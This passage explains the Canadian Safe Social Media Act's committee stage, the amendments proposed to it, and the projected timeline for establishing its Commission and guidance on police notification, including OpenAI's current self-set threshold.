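Miller appeared before the committee around the end of November and cited Tumbler Ridge as an example of the real-world harm the bill was meant to address. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that he had repeatedly said he was "open to amendments". The article expressed scepticism because ministers usually say this and the government's majority lets it vote down any change it dislikes.

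The amendments under discussion mostly concerned social media. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, proposed delaying the age limit until the Commission could assess safety plans. She also wanted the bill to list subjects the plans must cover, including addictive design and "interactive safeguards". The Conservatives wanted a narrower definition of hate speech. Miller has said he is interested in extending the bill to large gaming platforms such as Roblox, where Van Rootselaar had built a simulation of a massacre. None of the amendments MediaPolicy.ca described would create a duty to notify the police.

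As of 5 December, the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. The bill would then need to pass the House and the Senate, and cabinet would have to bring it into force, possibly in stages. The Canadian Press reported in June that the Commission would take about 18 months to set up. According to Geist, Conservative MP Jacob Mantle cited a government estimate in the October debate that it would take 12 to 18 months or more to appoint the Commission's members and issue rules or guidance.

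If Parliament passed the bill by mid-2027 and work on setting up the Commission began then, the Commission would probably start operating between mid-2028 and early 2029. Its guidelines on calling the police could come later, because it must first consult the RCMP and the privacy commissioner. Until then, OpenAI would keep setting its own threshold. The review of whether to make notification compulsory would probably not begin before 2030.
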